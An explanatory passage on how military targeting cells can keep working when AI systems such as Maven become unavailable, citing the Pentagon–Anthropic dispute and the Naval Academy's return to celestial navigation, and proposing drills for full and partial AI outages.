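Personnel can lose access to an AI system for reasons other than enemy action. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an order took a model away from its users. The Air Force strategy promises "robust fallback mechanisms" and AI that still works with a poor connection. Backup software is useful, but it can also fail, so some personnel still need to remember how to do the work without it.

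New systems can also remove old fallbacks. The 166th was moving from a program that ran on the unit's own servers to Maven, which needs only a user licence. This leaves soldiers with less equipment to carry, but they may have less to work with when the connection drops unless they keep local copies of the essential data.

Armed forces have revived abandoned skills before. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 because of worries that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The sextants and tables it needed were still available. A targeting cell would have a harder time returning to manual work, because its manual procedures depend on current target files and no-strike lists that may exist only in the software.

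A drill without the AI system should start with whatever the staff saved before the examiner shut the system down. They might find that their latest copy of the no-strike list is three weeks old, or that nobody has the artillery unit's radio frequency. If the cell normally handles 200 targets a day but can manage only 15 by hand, the commander has to choose which 15 matter most, and should practice making that choice before a war.

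Drills should also cover partial failures. The examiner can leave the map running but freeze one of its data feeds, so that enemy lorries still appear where they were at 09:00. The examiner then scores the cell on how long it takes to notice and how many targets it approves in the meantime.
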